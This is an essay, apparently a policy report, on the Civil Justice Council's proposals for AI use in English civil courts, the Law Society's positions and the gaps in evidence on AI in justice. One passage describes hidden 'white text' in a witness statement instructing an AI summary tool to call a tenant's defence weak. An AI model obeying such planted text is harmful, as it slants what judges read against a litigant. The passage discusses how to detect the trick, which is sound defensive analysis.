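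The Civil Justice Council had begun its own work before that guidance came out. According to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, it agreed in January 2025 to set up the working group, which included one representative of the Law Society. The group had to decide whether the courts needed rules on lawyers' use of AI, and it published an interim report for consultation on 17 February 2026.

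The group proposed no new rule for claims, defences and written legal arguments, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. It expected that people would soon struggle to tell when a lawyer had used AI, because legal software increasingly includes it. A compulsory declaration could also cause delay by raising more questions for the court.

Evidence was different because witnesses are supposed to use their own words. If a tenant tells her solicitor that the boiler was "dodgy from around Christmas", an AI tool might change this to "the boiler was defective from 25 December", which reads better but contains a date she never gave. The group therefore proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not been used to generate, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the content of a witness statement for trial. Experts could use AI but would have to explain how. The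 group cited a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role.

The final report came out at the end of October 2026 with 15 recommendations. It kept this division between evidence and lawyers' own documents but changed the declaration about witness statements. Legal Futures reported that the witness, rather than the lawyer, would now declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. The wider wording probably reflects the consultation. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* says that responses published in July raised the fear that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence".

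The word "influenced" may be too broad. A tenant who asks a chatbot what matters in a dispute about a boiler, and then writes her whole statement herself, might not know whether she can honestly sign.

None of the 15 recommendations is in force. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for civil courts, would have to draft a practice direction (detailed instructions that supplement the rules) and get it approved. Changes to civil procedure usually take effect in April or October, so April 2027 is probably the earliest date. Judges don't have to wait for this, and in November one told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with the council's recommendation (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

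| Date | Safeguards | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Council agrees to set up its working group | |
| April 2025 | | Judges get access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat |
| June 2025 | High Court warns lawyers about invented cases | |
| September 2025 | | A tax tribunal judge confirms using Copilot in a reported decision |
| October 2025 | Current judicial guidance | |
| February 2026 | Council's interim report | |
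| May 2026 | | Best AI model passes 7.1% of Harvey's legal tasks |
| July 2026 | Council publishes the consultation responses | |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI launches personal agents |
| October 2026 | Judges' position statement; council's final report | |
| November 2026 | | Best model passes 27.1% of tasks on a later version of Harvey's test |
| April 2027 | Probably the earliest date for new rules | |

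The council took 21 months from setting up a group to making recommendations, which isn't especially slow for court procedure. But Prince cites Thomson Reuters figures that put the share of lawyers using generative AI at 14% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The council's subject at the start was software that writes text, and before it finished, members of the public could subscribe to software that sends emails and makes payments.

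The new declarations would still cover text that an agent wrote, because the council wants to regulate the result of using AI rather than the tool. They would not cover an agent filing a claim, picking the defendant or accepting an offer, because these acts are not witness statements or expert reports.

The council's work on disclosure, when each side gives the other its relevant documents, comes closest to covering AI agents. In large cases, people test an AI system on sample documents and can then let it search the rest on its own, so the software in effect determines what the other side will see. The working group knew of no dispute over this that had needed a judge, and saw no pressing need for a rule. That is encouraging, but the parties who can afford such systems usually have lawyers who can challenge each other's methods, unlike a tenant whose landlord uses an AI agent to search the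 landlord's own files for evidence about a boiler.

### Conduct that no rule covers

The warning is mostly wrong if "outpaced" means that no rule exists. Broad duties not to mislead the court or sign false statements apply whatever tool someone uses, and judges have adapted them quickly. Prince describes a 2026 case in which a claimant gave evidence while wearing smart glasses. The judge concluded that someone was coaching him through a connection between the glasses and his phone, and rejected all his evidence without needing a rule about smart glasses.

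Some apparent gaps in the rules are problems of detection. The council's interim report mentions "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. A landlord could hide an instruction in his witness statement telling any AI tool to describe the tenant's defence as weak. If the judge's summary tool followed it, the summary would be slanted. Trying to deceive a court this way is already wrong, so a new ban on white text would add little. Software that searches every incoming file for hidden text would help more.

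The gaps in the safeguards include the lack of a specific duty to keep an agent's records and of any rule on who decides how cautious a triage agent must be before it leaves a debt case out of those that people read. But HMCTS has no triage agent yet, so a rule adopted before it buys one would still be in time.

### People whom the rules don't reach

The warning is much stronger when applied to people without lawyers. The council's main safeguard for claims and defences is the name of a responsible lawyer, but most tenants facing eviction have no lawyer at the hearing. The working group's terms of reference excluded litigants in person. The group said regulating them would be difficult because no professional body can discipline them and because discouraging them from using AI could reduce access to justice. They might also ignore a duty to declare their use of AI.

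Those reasons are sensible, but they led the council to spend 21 months on the people who already had the most rules. In its final report, it called for guidance for litigants in person to be considered "as a matter of urgency". The council has less influence over the companies that sell consumer agents, because it makes recommendations about court procedure, not product standards. It also deals only with civil justice, so its declarations would not apply in criminal trials or in disputes between separated parents in the family court.

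Birss has suggested another approach, a strict page limit for litigants in person when they set out their case. Legal Futures reported that this would help judges struggling with long AI-drafted claims. The limit would apply whether or not a litigant used AI, and a court could check it in seconds. An AI agent could also easily meet the limit by cutting 17 pages to three on request. But a short document can be as inaccurate as a long one, and a litigant with a complicated case may not know what to cut.

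### Rules that nobody checks

Lawyers face sufficient penalties for false citations, but too few checks. A court that discovers a false citation can publicly criticise the lawyer, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or call in the police. Invented cases kept appearing after the High Court listed these powers in June 2025. Some lawyers may not have heard of the judgment, but others probably thought nobody would check their citations.

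When the courts use AI, policy documents and judicial guidance treat having a person check the result as the main safeguard. The best evidence on whether this works is a July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation by Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge, who concluded that nobody knows. She found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether human oversight was effective or whether people could keep it up.

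If judges in practice approve AI summaries after a glance, the duty to verify them gives litigants false reassurance, which is more serious than a missing rule. The rule-makers have no figures that would show whether this is happening.

### What Sargeant's review measured

Sargeant carried out a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject and identifies gaps, but doesn't test anything or combine results into an overall estimate. She searched academic, policy and other published work on AI in administrative, civil and family justice in the UK, and used foreign evidence where she could argue that it applied. She also mapped the 45 tools mentioned earlier. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that twelve of them help courts and tribunals with tasks such as transcription and listing.

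Her central finding was that evaluations measure efficiency but not the outcomes that matter most to the people involved in a case. She found no study of what happened to anyone whose case went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting. For example, a tribunal might test a transcription tool and find that it saves the judge 40 minutes per hearing. The next claimant may wait less as a result, but the test doesn't show whether the tool misheard claimants with strong accents, or whether any of them lost because of it.

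Most of the evaluations she found relied on staff reporting how much time they had saved and how satisfied they were. Staff can be wrong about both. For example, someone who finishes a draft in ten minutes may forget to count the twenty minutes spent correcting it the next day.

Much of the academic research also concerns specialised models, while UK justice bodies mainly use general-purpose ones. The public may care about things that neither researchers nor justice bodies measure. Sargeant found attitude studies and experiments suggesting that even limited use of AI to assist a tribunal can make the process seem less fair and less dignified, though people's responses to an imagined hearing may differ from how they feel after a real one.

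Jones also reports Sargeant's analysis of more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. About 70% of the questions contained no facts about the person's situation. Neither an AI tool nor a lawyer can reliably answer "Can my landlord evict me?" without details of the tenancy, the notice or the arrears.

Jones presents this as evidence that ordinary people aren't benefiting from AI, but the figure shows only that people ask incomplete questions, not whether the answers helped them. It may also be out of date for agents, because an agent with access to a tenant's email can find the notice, and a better-designed chatbot can ask for it. The new risk is that the agent finds the wrong notice without the tenant realising.

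A lack of evidence also does not mean that the tools do harm. Sargeant writes that the justice system has a weaker tradition of independent evaluation than other public services, so nobody properly measured many of its older procedures either. That is a reason not to blame AI for the whole gap in evidence, but the speed of adoption makes the gap harder to close. If a study takes 18 months and the ministry replaces the model every six, the results will describe a system that the courts stopped using a year earlier.

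HMCTS could avoid some of this by introducing a tool in different courts at different times, in random order. It could then compare courts with and without the tool on how many defendants replied to claims, how many later asked to set a judgment aside and how many of those succeeded. The courts already collect most of this information. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole process, even if the supplier updated the model halfway through.

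### What the Law Society has asked for

The Law Society made its most detailed requests in May 2026, in reply to the council's consultation. It asked the SRA to explain how solicitors' duties apply when they prepare court documents with AI, and to review its code of conduct (Solicitor News, *Law Society calls for clear rules on AI use in court*, 2026). The explanation would have to be specific to be useful. If an agent prepares 500 debt claims a month, for example, a solicitor needs to know how many to read and which steps to approve in advance. In its final report, the council partly supports the request. It wants the legal regulators to include responsible AI use in professional training, but only to "explore the possibility" of joint guidance, so they could decide against issuing any.

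The Law Society also wanted HMCTS to publish simple guidance for court users. One page could tell people to look up every case in the National Archives' free database and to read a claim before signing it. This is probably the cheapest of the proposals, but it would do less for the joiner, whose agent might click past the page to reach the signature box. The council agreed that litigants in person need guidance, but decided that it and the rule committee should be the ones to consider it.

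Another request was for new rules requiring people to disclose when they have used AI in a court document. The council accepted this for evidence but rejected it for lawyers' own documents. It also rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the tool. The working group had feared that such a duty might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Thorne (2026) reports that the Law Society considered transparency measures important but insufficient, since solicitors can't oversee AI properly without training and support from their firms.

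New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI* led with the broadest request, that the Ministry of Justice hold a public consultation on AI across the whole justice system. The ministry would have to list the tools it uses or plans to use, explain what each does, and respond to objections. The list alone would be an improvement, since Sargeant had to assemble hers from scattered sources. The ministry does not appear to have agreed, and in June, a month after the request, it announced the AI assistants for the Crown Court.

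A consultation takes most of a year, so it would come too late for tools already in use. It could still affect larger decisions, such as whether AI should read the 8 million paper forms that HMCTS receives annually.

The Law Society went further in its October report, suggesting that oversight should extend to how courts buy AI, how developers design it and which default settings it has. This follows from its fear of invisible choices. If the contract for a triage agent required the court to approve how readily the agent flags vulnerable debtors, somebody accountable would have to make that choice. HMCTS could also insist on access for independent testers, a log of each decision and the right to move its data to another supplier. It needs no new law for any of this, but it must be willing to insist on these terms before it signs. The judges' own steering group already provides some of this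 oversight by assessing new products before judges use them.

Consumer products are harder for the state to influence because no public body buys them. It could shape their design only through legislation or a consumer regulator. For the joiner, the most important default is whether her agent asks before it sends a letter or files a claim. A rule requiring every agent to ask first would be simple to write, but it might achieve little if users got 30 approval requests a day and learned to tap "yes".

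### "Existing framework sufficient"

In January, nine months before the October report, the Law Society seemed to take the opposite view. New Law Journal's *Existing framework sufficient to regulate AI, says Law Society* (2026) reported that the Society saw no need to change the rules or introduce more legislation for AI in the legal sector. Jeffery blamed slow adoption on uncertainty, cost, data and skills, not on the burden of regulation.

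The context explains much of the difference. The Law Society was responding to a government proposal for an AI Growth Lab, a "sandbox" in which companies could test AI in regulated sectors under official supervision. The question was whether to relax rules that hinder such tests. The Law Society's position in *AI and lawtech* is that the sector needs "clarity, not deregulation". So "sufficient" was mainly an argument against removing protections. The same response asked for practical guidance, for reserved legal activities to stay with regulated professionals, and for consumer protection in legal technology sold to the public.

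The Law Society had raised its concern about other providers before. "Protecting legal consumers in the age of AI" was one of six key recommendations in its June 2025 report. It had also suggested an ombudsman for companies that resolve disputes online, as Legal Futures reported. The Law Society can therefore say, without contradicting itself, that the rules for solicitors are adequate but those for everyone else are not.

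This argument works better for October than for May. Asking the SRA to review its code could be consistent with the January position, since a review may lead to no changes. A new duty to disclose AI use in court documents is a change to the rules on any ordinary reading, and it would fall partly on solicitors. The Law Society could reply that court procedure is separate from the regulation of lawyers, but that distinction may matter little to a solicitor who has to sign the declaration.

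The January position is harder to defend for AI agents. The existing framework depends on identifying a responsible professional, and the October report argues that this becomes hard when a result comes from a chain of human and machine actions. Both positions can be true only if solicitors keep enough control over their agents to answer for them. The January claim is therefore best read as covering AI that a solicitor supervises, which in January 2026 was nearly all the AI in law firms.

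Ministers weren't persuaded to leave legal services out of the experiment. Lammy announced that the Growth Lab would focus first on the sector, according to Practice Source's *The justice system is to take centre stage*, a repost of a Law Gazette story.

### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules can first argue that the existing ones work. Those responsible for the false citations of 2025 and the use of smart glasses in 2026 faced consequences under duties that predate the technology. The council accepted this argument for lawyers. The argument is weaker for litigants in person, who have fewer duties, and for the courts' own systems, which opponents cannot check.

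The Post Office scandal shows how a duty of disclosure can fail to protect defendants. English law once required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that computers work unless there is evidence that they don't. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system. Prosecutors had a general duty to disclose material that undermined their case, but the defendants couldn't see inside the software to know what to ask for. A tenant who suspects that an AI agent misfiled her defence would face the same difficulty. In 2025 the Law Society cited Horizon when it called for regular review of computer systems used to produce evidence, and for disclosure of their technical standards.

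Rules made early can also stay in force long after they stop fitting the technology. Parliament banned photography in courts in 1925, before television, and Prince notes that it didn't create even limited exceptions until 2013. Rules about AI could become outdated much faster. Since 2024, the federal court for northern Texas has required lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on the first page. Judges will learn very little from that disclosure once nearly all lawyers use AI.

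Suppose 2% of AI-assisted documents contain a false citation, compared with 0.2% of others. If 10% of documents carry the notice, the average error rate is 0.38%, and a judge who checks only the marked documents finds errors at about five times that rate. If 90% carry it, the average is 1.82%, and the marked documents are barely worse than the rest:

2 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 5.3
2 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 1.1

In New South Wales, lawyers who use AI for written submissions must confirm in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. This rule should remain effective for longer, because the confirmation would be just as useful if everyone used AI. The English council's preference for regulating results follows similar reasoning, although the word "influenced" may become as uninformative as the Texas notice once every email program includes AI.

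The most humane objection to delay is that it denies people help. A tenant with an eviction hearing on Tuesday can't wait for a rule committee to act. The Legal Services Board's *LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services* (2026) found strong support among its panel for AI's potential to improve access to justice, and clear expectations of consumer protection. The board drew the panel from people who had used legal services, so the findings may be less representative of people who have never had any legal help.

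The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Requiring a regulator to approve every legal agent before its release could keep useful products from people for years, but requiring the agent to keep a record, or putting a page of guidance above the signature box, would delay almost nobody. Clear rules might even speed up adoption in law firms, if the Law Society is right that uncertainty is one thing holding them back.

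The harm from waiting also depends on how easily a decision can be reversed. The guidance for litigants in person can be rewritten in an afternoon if it turns out badly. But if HMCTS signs a ten-year contract for a triage system without a right to test it, it may have to pay to break the contract when a later rule comes in.
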